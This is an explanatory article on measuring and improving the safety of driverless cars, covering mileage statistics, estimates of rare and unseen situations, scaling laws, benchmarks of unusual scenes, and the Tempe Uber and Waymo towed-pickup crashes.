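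Published estimates differ partly because they use different safety targets. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists 5 billion miles from RAND to show a 20% improvement on human drivers, 5 billion from Volvo for 50%, and 30 billion from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, for 99.9%. It also objects that these estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. The rule of three avoids this problem because it doesn't use a normal distribution.

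Measuring less serious harm takes far fewer miles. RAND counts 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million injury-free miles would support the same kind of claim. Driverless Future, a commentator's blog, counts crashes with injuries instead of injured people and gets 5.4 million. A low injury rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the death rate is low, because a fault that appears only at high speed could add several deaths while hardly changing the number of injuries.

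By May 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 170 million miles with nobody at the wheel (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*), which is 62% of 275 million. Even if none of its crashes had been fatal, the rule of three would show only that its rate was below 1.76 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet could still be as much as 60% worse than the national average. That average is also a rough standard for a city taxi, since it includes country roads and motorways. The same mileage is more informative about more frequent events. According to Waymo's own data, it was 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians.

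The rule also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Adding up all of Waymo's miles therefore treats the risk as equal across its cities and software versions. In April 2026, the company filed a recall of 3,791 taxis after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. On faster roads, the software could slow the car but still drive it into standing water. Waymo sent an interim update and tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a full remedy.

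Strictly speaking, miles driven by an old version of the software don't count as evidence for a new one. If the new version has driven ten million miles without a death, those miles alone show only that its rate is below 30 deaths per 100 million miles. Engineers can reuse some of the older evidence if they show which behaviour the update leaves unchanged. That is fairly easy when the update is to a rule that keeps taxis off the road in heavy rain. It is much harder when a network is retrained, because its parameters affect its output across all inputs.

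The evidence divides by city in the same way. Waymo operates in ten cities, and an equal split would give each 17 million miles, enough to show a rate below about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, or 16 times the national average. Pooling the cities gives a tighter bound, but only on the average across them, and a million dry miles in Phoenix provide very little evidence about driving on a flooded road in San Antonio.

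### Types of situation nobody has seen

Engineers can't list the situations they have never met, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. Alan Turing devised the method for codebreaking during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If N observations include N₁ types that occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is

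N₁ / N

The reasoning is that we can treat one of the N observations, picked at random, as if it were the next one. Its type is missing from the others only if that type occurred exactly once, and the chance of picking such an observation is N₁/N.

Suppose the taxi company has recorded 2,000 encounters with objects lying on the road and sorted them into 140 types, such as sofas, ladders and tyres. If 60 of the types occurred once, the estimate is 60/2,000 = 3%, so about one in every 33 objects will be of a type the company has never recorded. The answer depends heavily on how the engineers define a type. Here are four ways of sorting the same invented recordings:

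| Definition of a type | Number of types | Seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any object on the road | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Broad group, such as furniture | 12 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Kind of object, such as a sofa | 140 | 60 | 3% |
| Object with its exact position and lighting | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% |

A useful definition puts two objects in the same category if the network is likely to recognise both or miss both, and the car should respond to them in the same way. A sofa and an armchair may share a category, but a thin ladder lying flat probably belongs in another. Engineers can check by testing whether a detector trained only on one object recognises the other.

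Real datasets often use much broader types. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorts 4,021 unusual driving scenes from Waymo's logs into eleven types. "Foreign object debris" includes animals, furniture, broken glass and flooded roads, and "others" holds any scene that doesn't fit the other ten. Because "others" can hold any scene, no scene can count as a new type, and the Good-Turing estimate is useless until someone sorts the scenes into narrower types.

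The estimate also assumes that observations are independent and that the world doesn't change. A camera may record 300 frames of one sofa, so engineers have to count encounters instead of frames to avoid treating one sofa as 300. And no calculation on data from before the scooters arrived could have predicted them. A large fleet can also meet new things often, even if they appear in only a small percentage of trips. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so if one trip in 100,000 included something new, its cars would meet something new about five times a week.

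### The heavy tail

In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that repairing every weakness as soon as it shows up on the road may barely improve safety if the surprises come from a heavy tail. A heavy tail contains a huge number of types of surprise, each very rare, that together are still fairly common. With such a tail, the taxi would keep encountering surprises at almost the same rate, nearly all of them for the first time.

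Two hypothetical fleets illustrate the difference. Each encounters a surprise every 10,000 miles on average. The first fleet's surprises come from 100 types that each occur once per million miles, while the second's come from 100,000 types that each occur once per billion miles. Both fleets drive three million miles, and engineers fix every type of surprise the fleet encounters.

| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
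|---|---|---|
| Types repaired | about 95 | about 300 |
| Share of types still unseen | 5% | 99.7% |
| Miles between surprises afterwards | about 200,000 | about 10,030 |

The second team has made three times as many repairs as the first for an improvement of 0.3%. To match the first team's twentyfold improvement, it would have to drive three billion miles. A Good-Turing estimate can distinguish the two cases. If the engineers keep logging types they have already repaired, both teams record about 300 surprises, but the first sees about 15 types only once and the second about 299. A team that has seen almost every problem on its list only once should therefore not expect to finish the list.

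Liu and Feng attribute the difficulty to the rarity of critical events and think the shape of the tail is not essential. That is fair for a network learning about one type of event, because the noise depends on how rare that type is. But the shape does matter to a team working through its surprises one at a time, as the example of the two fleets shows.

Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's logs for unusual scenes, using rules and a language model, and 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, met their criteria. Human reviewers kept about 30% of these, which reduced the share to 0.03%, or r ≈ 3.5. A death at the rate for human drivers has r ≈ 8 per mile. The search can't show how heavy the tail is, because it would have missed any unusual scene that matched none of the criteria.

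### Why a network may need fewer examples

A network may be able to handle a type of surprise it has never met, though the calculation with the two fleets assumes it can't. A detector that has seen many pedestrians on dry afternoons and many cars in the rain may recognise a pedestrian in the rain after only a few examples, or none. If it could learn the effect of each condition separately, the taxi's data would have to cover only the 40 individual values on the list, not the million or so combinations of them. In Koopman's terms, one repair could then remove thousands of types at once.

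People are the best evidence that driving can be learned without vast amounts of driving data. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, which at 25 miles per hour is under 2,500 miles. Hardly any learners use that time to practise for rare cases such as a sofa on the motorway. A future driving system that could reason about what it sees might also need much less data.

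The hundred hours leave out most of what a learner has learned, however, because a 17-year-old has already spent years watching how things move. Developers try to give a network similar background knowledge by training it on images and text from the internet before training it on driving data. The training data for the resulting vision-language models includes many sofas and ladders, but rarely as a driver would see them. Liu and Feng call such models promising but warn that they sometimes hallucinate.

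Quick learning would also not reduce the 275 million miles. An examiner can pass a person after a short drive because there is long experience of how people drive after passing the test. There is no such experience with a new kind of network, so its developer has to supply the evidence in some other way.

### What the scaling laws measured

If networks generalised as well as people do, more driving data would soon stop helping. Researchers can check whether this happens with a scaling law, a formula that relates a network's error to the amount of data, the size of the network or the computing power used for training.

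Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network from NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. It received images from a front camera and predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. The researchers tested it in areas it had not seen in training and measured how far the predicted end point lay from the real one. With the error at 16 hours set to about 1, x hours of data gave

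error ≈ 0.543 + 1.358 · x^(−0.396)

Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. The team estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. By the team's formula, even unlimited data would reduce the remaining error by only about 7%.

That limit applies to this network, not to driving in general. When Naumann and colleagues enlarged the network from 18.4 to 31.5 million parameters, it needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one's performance with 8,192. Both networks still needed far more hours than a human learner, who has nearly finished learning to drive after a hundred.

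The results were worse when the network had to drive. On two simulated motorway routes with little traffic, the average distance before the car left the road levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of data. The researchers partly blame the difference between copying a driver and driving. A small steering error takes the car to a position where the human drivers never were, so the network has no examples of how to get back. Recordings of recoveries would help with this, but more recordings of good driving add very little.

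In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results from Waymo. They used 447,000 hours of human driving to train 84 models that predict how road users will move. Performance improved as a power law of computing power. Closed-loop driving also improved, with larger models failing in fewer simulated scenarios. A failure meant a collision or making much more or less progress than the human driver had. According to their fit, the best use of ten times the computing power is a model about four times larger, trained on nearly three times as much data.

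The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Waymo's models received a processed description of the scene instead of camera images, and their size increased with the amount of data. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that the best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power. The researchers suspect that driving needs more data because less common behaviour is hard to capture. Their curve flattened slightly towards the end, possibly because the models were approaching the limit of how predictable traffic is, but the researchers also name repeated data and the simplified scene description as possible causes.

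Sometimes the number of recorded hours does not yet limit a model's performance. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found that, for models trained to generate driving video, repeated passes over the same footage worked about as well as fresh footage. However, this finding concerns the quality of generated video, and repeating footage that contains no scooters does not add examples of them.

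All these laws describe averages, which rare cases barely affect. Suppose unusual scenes make up 0.03% of a test set, as in Waymo's logs, and the error on them is ten times the usual one. They account for about 0.3% of the total error, so removing all of it would still fall short of the 1% improvement for which NVIDIA's network needs 4,000 hours. The network could also gain that 1% without getting any better at the unusual scenes. Which hours a team adds therefore matters at least as much as how many. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding scenarios at random.

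### Results on unusual scenes

Since 2025, researchers have published several tests made up of unusual scenes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) has 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something that was not in the models' training data, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes. For a hand-written program with access to the simulator's own data, it was only 1.8% lower, so the unfamiliar routes were not simply harder to drive. The table also includes TFv6, a newer model whose results appear in *BLUE* (2026).

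| Driving model | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| SimLingo, a vision-language model | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| TFv6 | Camera and lidar | 93.3% | 70.7% | 24.3% |
| Hand-written program | Simulator's own data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

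SimLingo learned from images and text before it learned to drive, yet its performance fell more on unfamiliar routes than TransFuser++'s did. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though it was given the exact position of every object, so better perception would not have prevented the drop. TFv6 is clearly the best of the learned models on unfamiliar routes, but its relative drop is no smaller than that of TransFuser++. The models are improving on both familiar and unfamiliar routes, but the gap between the two is not closing. These are simulated scenes, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the numbers carry over to real roads.

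Models that write out their reasoning before they act do better on some tests. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected a thousand real scenes with roadworks, accidents, bad weather and similar difficulties. The best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, scored 5.06 for its planned path, and the best model that did not reason scored 3.52. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general-purpose model without driving-specific training, scored 4.18. That is probably the most striking evidence for the optimists. But another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored only 3.13, and most of the average scores correspond to faults such as driving at the wrong speed or ignoring an instruction. Even the most consistent model fully followed its own reasoning in only about half the scenes, and Alpamayo 2 did so in 14%.

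These models also differ in size and training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, made a cleaner comparison by training versions of one model on the same unusual scenes, with and without explanations of where things were, what the driver decided and what would have happened otherwise. Training with the explanations raised the planning score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100. Having a model write out its reasoning while planning made it more than eight times slower without improving its planning. The benefit came from learning more from each example, which helps a team that has few examples of rare cases.

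Huang and colleagues also tested an earlier reasoning model, Alpamayo-1.5, without training it on their scenes. It scored 50.45, while two models without reasoning that had been trained on those scenes scored 55.65 and 57.86. Alpamayo-1.5 avoided collisions about as well as the other two, so its lower score is weak evidence that it generalised poorly. It lost points mainly because its paths were less like those of the human drivers, and that similarity counts for half of the score's weighted part. But the other cars in this test replayed their recorded movements and did not react, so the test can't show whether Alpamayo-1.5 would avoid collisions in real traffic.

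The taxi's engineers can't work out from general results like these how many images of cyclists in low sun they need. They can estimate it by training the detector on a quarter, half and all of their images of such cyclists, and counting how many it misses in a separate set each time. If the number of misses falls steeply, more images are worth collecting. If it stays flat, a larger network or a better camera may help more. They should not extrapolate very far from these results, though. Naumann and colleagues fitted a formula to results from up to 2,048 hours of data. It predicted that their network would reach a certain error with 4,793 hours, but it took 8,192.

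## Trace how an uncovered input becomes a hazard

A mistake in one part of the driving software does no harm until another part of the car acts on it. For each stage of the driving chain, engineers therefore ask what it receives, what it outputs, what the next stage assumes about that output, and how long an error can last before a collision becomes unavoidable.

### Perception: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system of its own, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct what the software had done.

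The software combined readings from lidar, radar and cameras, and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted each object's path from its previous positions (its tracking history) and a typical goal for its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was normally to follow the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path as if it had just appeared.

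| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
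| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Detects an emergency and holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The woman was walking across the road, but each time the software changed its label for her, it had only one position to work from and couldn't detect her movement. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label of "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until she was already partly in front of it.

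Uber's software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and doing so in a single frame would not have solved the problem. Uber's engineers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software gave such pedestrians no goal. It could predict that they would keep crossing only from their measured movement, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

The crash happened inside the ODD, since Uber allowed tests on this mapped route by day or night, on dry or wet roads, at up to 45 mph. The woman's behaviour was out of scope because the engineers had not specified the system to handle it. Yet the company knew to expect such behaviour. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training prepared them for jaywalkers. More recordings of the same road would not have fixed the problem by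 themselves, because nobody had turned what the operators knew into a software requirement.

### The delay before braking

When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's design made it withhold braking for one second. During that second, the software was supposed to check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

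After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, but only 1.2 seconds remained. The car could have braked harder, since the police measured an average deceleration of about 9 m/s² on that road.

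The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed video of the remaining one.

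Uber later changed nearly every part of this arrangement, which helps to separate the failures:

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | What Uber changed |
|---|---|---|
| The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian | Performance of perception | Updated the software |
| It dropped her tracking history with every new label | Design of prediction | Kept the history when a label changes |
| It had no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Specification | Added that goal |
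| It waited a second and would not brake hard just to soften an impact | Design of the emergency response | Removed the delay and allowed such braking |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | Design of the vehicle | Left it on during automated driving |
| The operator was not watching the road | Supervision | Restored the second operator and monitored attention in real time |

Only the first row concerns what the perception software could recognise, and even there the public record doesn't establish a training gap. The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the sensors and labels but not the training data. People pushing bicycles at night may have been rare in that data. Another possible cause is the rule for combining sensor data, which gave some tracking methods priority over others and accounted for how recent each observation was.

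One simulation suggests how much the other rows mattered. Uber ran the crash data through its September 2018 software and told the NTSB that the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. That version contained several changes, so the result doesn't show which was decisive. Uber's engineers also knew by then which case the original software had failed on.

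Volvo simulated the crash with its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off partly because Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. In 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, obtained similar results with a real XC90 and a moving dummy. A fatal crash was therefore still avoidable after more than four seconds of wrong labels.

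The NTSB also identified contributing factors outside the software, including Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Recording the Tempe crash only as "pedestrian not recognised" would omit most of what the investigation found.

### Why the next frame may not help

A camera supplies many frames a second, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may also miss them in the next. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person ten times in a row would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the detector instead always recognised nine out of ten people and always missed the tenth, its error rate would still be 10%, but the chance of ten misses in a row would be one in ten.

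Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. Successive frames show the same person in the same coat, under the same street light, to a network with the same parameters. Whatever caused the first error is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If the errors in any two of n frames have a correlation of ρ, an average over the n frames is only as reliable as an average over

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

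independent frames. With 50 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

The percentage of wrong frames also does not measure the sequence of errors. If the software had labeled the woman a bicycle throughout, it would have been wrong just as often, but it would have kept her tracking history and could have compared her sideways movement with its assumption about lanes. Testers therefore need to record how long each run of errors lasts and how often an object's label changes, as well as the percentage of wrong frames.

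How long a run of errors can safely last depends on how much time the car needs to brake. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of first detecting the woman would have stopped the car before it reached her. The software recognized the emergency 4.4 seconds after that first detection. At a lower speed, or with a longer view of the road, the same errors might have caused only late braking.

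### Prediction: a pickup towed backwards

A car can detect an object and still hit it if it predicts the object's movement wrongly. On 11 December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless taxis hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which the company filed with the US road-safety regulator, a tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane, pulling the pickup backwards behind it. The pickup was at an angle, partly in the lane to the right, where the first taxi was approaching from behind. The taxi's front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and the second taxi hit the pickup. Both taxis were empty, and nobody was hurt.

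Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. According to the filing, the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so it kept travelling off to one side instead of swinging in behind the tow truck. The pickup was facing backwards, so these were its front wheels, which normally steer it.

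Waymo hasn't published the path that its software predicted for the pickup. If the software treated the pickup as an ordinary vehicle, it may have predicted that the pickup would drive off in the direction it was facing. If the software recognised the tow, it may have predicted that the pickup would line up behind the truck. Either prediction could have put the pickup outside the taxi's lane by the time the taxi arrived. The planner would then have chosen a path that would have been sensible if the pickup had moved out of the way. Such a prediction becomes dangerous if the pickup is still in the lane once the taxi is too close to stop or steer round it.

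A conventional list of conditions would probably not have exposed the gap. The imaginary taxi company's list has entries for cars and lorries as the nearest road user, and tests with an ordinary pickup and an ordinary tow truck would have covered both entries. The scene was unusual because of the relation between the two vehicles, which the list doesn't include. The engineers could add "being towed" as a kind of movement, but they would first have to think of towing, and then of towing at an angle.

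The filing also does not give the cause of the error; Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in that field. NHTSA (2024), the regulator that received the filing, lists software as the affected component. The error could therefore be in a network trained on too few examples of towed vehicles or in a hand-written rule about how vehicles move. Waymo began sending out a correction nine days after the collisions, but this does not show which kind of error it was, since either could be quick to fix.

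In other recalls, the choice of action was at least part of the problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns taxis that, to avoid blocking a school bus, could drive on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns the flooded road in San Antonio, where slowing down was not enough.

Waymo called the towing arrangement "exceptionally rare", which is consistent with a second collision minutes later because both involved the same pickup. The second collision shows why miles driven by a fleet are not independent. All 444 taxis in the recall had the affected software, so if one misjudges a strange load, the next is likely to repeat the mistake, whereas a second human driver may judge the load correctly. The number of collisions then depends largely on how many taxis meet the pickup before it leaves the road.

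### Why unusual movement is hard to predict

Prediction networks learn from recorded paths, most of which show vehicles following a lane or slowing gently. In *SAIL*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the difficulty of predicting unusual movements to training that minimises average error, which favours common movements. They also argue that researchers have defined unusual movements too narrowly, since some rare movements are easy to predict and some common ones are dangerous. They therefore sort paths by how badly a basic model predicts them, how soon they could lead to a collision, and how complicated the movement is.

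Their model uses these measures to decide which paths to vary and emphasise in training. On two public datasets, it reduced the error on the hardest 1% of cases by up to 28.8% compared with earlier models. That gain is useful, but it is the best result, and the percentage alone isn't enough to tell whether the remaining error is small enough to avoid a collision. The hardest 1% also includes only situations that somebody recorded. The pickup in Phoenix might not have counted as complicated, because the measure is based on sudden changes in acceleration and on turning, and a towed vehicle can roll smoothly.

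### Planning: work zones

Roadworks are unfamiliar in several ways at once. Perception has to recognise cones, barrels and temporary signs. Prediction has to deal with workers and with drivers who merge at unusual places. The planner may have to cross a double yellow line, which it should never do on an ordinary day, while its map still shows the road as it was before the works.

Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, call work zones a persistent failure mode for commercial driving systems. To study these zones, they reconstructed 4,244 simulated scenes from ordinary dashcam videos recorded in 17 US cities. They selected 2,201 in which the human driver's recorded path scored above 90 out of 100 in the simulator, which suggests that the reconstructed road, objects and path were consistent with each other. They then ran five planners in the simulator and gave each one the exact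 position of every reconstructed object, so detection errors could not explain a low score.

| Planner | Type | Standard score | Score without moving traffic | Score with all mapped lanes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 32.2 | 30.9 |
| Pluto, learned version | Learned | 32.7 | 31.0 | 43.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 53.0 | 56.4 | 57.4 |
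| Pluto, hybrid version | Learned, with a rule-based safety mechanism | 57.5 | 62.2 | 68.8 |

Removing all moving traffic changed most scores only slightly, so the layout of the work zone was the main difficulty. The planners often failed to make the lane changes that the temporary channels required. Pluto's input includes lane centre lines, which probably helps on a normal road but hurts when cones lead traffic away from those lines. Its scores rose by about ten points when the simulator treated every mapped lane as open.

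The planners also failed in different ways. Diffusion Planner collided in 51.8% of scenes. PlanTF collided in only 4.3%, mainly because it hardly moved forward. PDM-Closed was cautious too, and its rules don't allow it to change lanes. A team that counted only collisions would rate PlanTF far above Diffusion Planner, even though a taxi that stops at every set of cones also causes problems.

None of the learned planners had trained on these work zones. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PlanTF on them, data from just one city improved its score across all 17. Data from ten cities produced most of the total gain, and data from all 17 brought PlanTF level with Diffusion Planner, which had not trained on work zones. The gap was therefore partly due to a shortage of examples, and variety between cities helped to reduce it. But PlanTF's final score was still less than half that of PDM-Closed, which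 also had no work-zone training.

The standard score is strict because it treats only the lanes near the human driver's route as open and penalises a planner that finds another safe route. The test is otherwise easier than driving on a real street, since the scenes come from daytime videos in good weather, there are no traffic lights, and the planner never has to read a temporary sign. Ghosh and colleagues don't know how well the scores predict performance on the road.

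### Control: how small errors add up

Engineers often train a driving network by imitation, teaching it to copy the actions of human drivers in recordings. Such a network can be very accurate on the recordings and still drift off the road. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second points half a degree away from the lane's direction, it moves about 13 centimetres sideways every second. With half a metre to spare on each side, it reaches the line in about four seconds.

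Human drivers correct such a drift early, so the recordings contain few examples of it. Naumann and colleagues suspected that their network had this weakness. Each wrong steering command takes the car further from what the network has learned, which makes the next command more likely to be wrong. The car's own steering errors produce the unfamiliar input, even without a strange object or bad weather.

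Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a network makes T decisions on a drive, and each bad step costs at most 1. Let ε be its average chance of choosing a different action from the human's, measured in situations that the human driver reaches. Then

expected cost of the network ≤ expected cost of the human + T²ε

The T² in the bound comes from assuming the worst after the first mistake. If the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, a first mistake at step 1 can spoil all T steps, one at step 2 can spoil T − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives at most εT(T + 1)/2, roughly half of T²ε. The full T²ε also allows for mistakes concentrated at the start of the drive, where they can spoil the most steps.

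For one minute at ten decisions a second, T = 600. With ε = 0.00001, or one mistake in 100,000 decisions, the car takes on average at most 600² × 0.00001 = 3.6 extra bad steps, or 0.36 seconds of bad driving. At least 99.4% of such minutes would pass without any mistake, but in a few the car might leave the lane and not return. Doubling the drive to two minutes raises the limit fourfold, to 14.4 bad steps.

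### Training on the situations the car reaches

A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a network on human driving and let it drive. They record the situations it reaches, including its drifts towards the edge of the lane, and ask an expert for the right action in each. They add these examples to the dataset, retrain the network and repeat the process. The network learns to recover from its own errors.

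Under favourable conditions, the limit on the extra cost then grows roughly in proportion to T:

extra cost ≤ uTε + a smaller term

Here u is the most bad steps that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If we leave out the smaller term, the limit for u = 1, T = 600 and ε = 0.00001 is 0.006 bad steps, compared with 3.6 before.

Both numbers are upper bounds, so they don't show that a car trained with DAgger drives 600 times better. A network trained by plain imitation may do much better than its bound if its recordings include recoveries. Also, ε in the first bound is the error on situations the human reaches, while in DAgger's bound it is the error on situations the network reaches itself, where a low value may be harder to achieve. If one wrong turn of the wheel sends the car off a bridge, even an expert can't recover, so u can be as large as T and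 DAgger's bound is again proportional to T².

DAgger is also dangerous to use on a real road, because a partly trained network has to get into bad situations before an expert can label them with the correct actions. Simulation avoids that danger. It also lets engineers replace the expert with a reward for making progress and penalties for collisions or leaving the road. In this form of closed-loop training, the network tries actions, encounters the resulting situations and adjusts its parameters to increase the total reward.

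Ordinary simulated traffic would still produce few dangerous situations. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a method that trains a second model to create them. This attacker generates possible paths for another road user and favours those that would most reduce the driving network's reward. Its ideal choice gives each path Y a probability proportional to

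P₀(Y) · exp(−J(Y)/τ)

where P₀(Y) is how likely the path is in normal traffic, J(Y) is the reward the driving network would earn against it, and τ controls how strongly the attacker prefers harmful paths. Suppose one driver cuts in sharply, reducing the reward to 20, while another merges politely and leaves it at 50. If both paths are equally common and τ is 10, the attacker chooses the sharp one e³, or about 20, times as often. The term P₀ discourages it from inventing traffic that no street would produce.

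ADV-0 trains the driving network and the attacker in turns. As the network learns to handle sharp cut-ins, those cut-ins reduce its reward less, and the attacker switches to something else. Earlier methods often trained against a fixed set of attacks or looked only for collisions, so a network could learn to avoid those particular crashes and still leave the road. ADV-0 can find both kinds of failure because the attacker is trained to reduce the same reward that the network is trained to increase.

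In the paper's experiments, the method exposed varied failures and made both learned policies and motion planners better at handling rare situations absent from their training. The paper also derives a guarantee linking performance in training to performance in rare real situations, but this guarantee applies to an idealised version of the method.

ADV-0 can change how other road users move, but not their appearance or the layout of the cones. It would train a network on drivers who cut in, and perhaps on pedestrians who step out unexpectedly. It would not have helped Uber's software recognise a woman pushing a bicycle. A pickup rolling backwards at an angle would appear only if the model of normal traffic gave that movement a reasonable probability, and a model trained on ordinary recordings would probably give it almost none.

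## Search for failures and prove what can be proved

Pairwise tests can miss a failure that occurs only when five particular values combine, and the taxi's engineers can't simulate all million or so combinations on their list. But they can use the result of each simulation to choose the next one, a method called search-based testing. They can also try to prove that part of the input space contains no failures, which is the aim of formal verification.

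### Steering simulations towards a collision

Suppose the engineers worry about cyclists who cross in front of the taxi at a junction. They describe the scene with a few numbers, such as the cyclist's speed, the height of the sun and the taxi's distance when the cyclist sets off. After each simulation, they score the danger, for example by the smallest gap between the taxi and the cyclist. If lowering the sun shrinks the gap from 4 metres to 2.5, the program lowers it further, or keeps it at that height and changes the cyclist's speed. The program continues until the gap reaches zero or the computing time runs out.

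Many search programs are genetic algorithms, which improve a population of scenes at once. *QUANTIVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a population of 100. In each round, the program kept the most dangerous 10% of scenes, made new ones by mixing the parameters of existing ones, and changed parameters at random with a probability of 0.2. Mixing can combine a dangerous sun angle from one scene with a dangerous speed from another. The random changes make the program less likely to get stuck near the first bad scene it finds.

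A search works well only if the score worsens before the failure happens. The gap to the cyclist might stay at 4 metres as the sun sinks, then drop to zero at the exact angle where the detector loses her. Until then all the scenes score the same, so the program can only choose the next scene at random. The engineers could add a second score, such as the distance at which the taxi first detects her, which may fall from 50 metres to 20 while the gap is still 4 metres. The choice of score also limits which failures a search finds. A search for small gaps moves away from scenes where the taxi stops in the middle of the road for no reason, because the taxi hits nothing in them.

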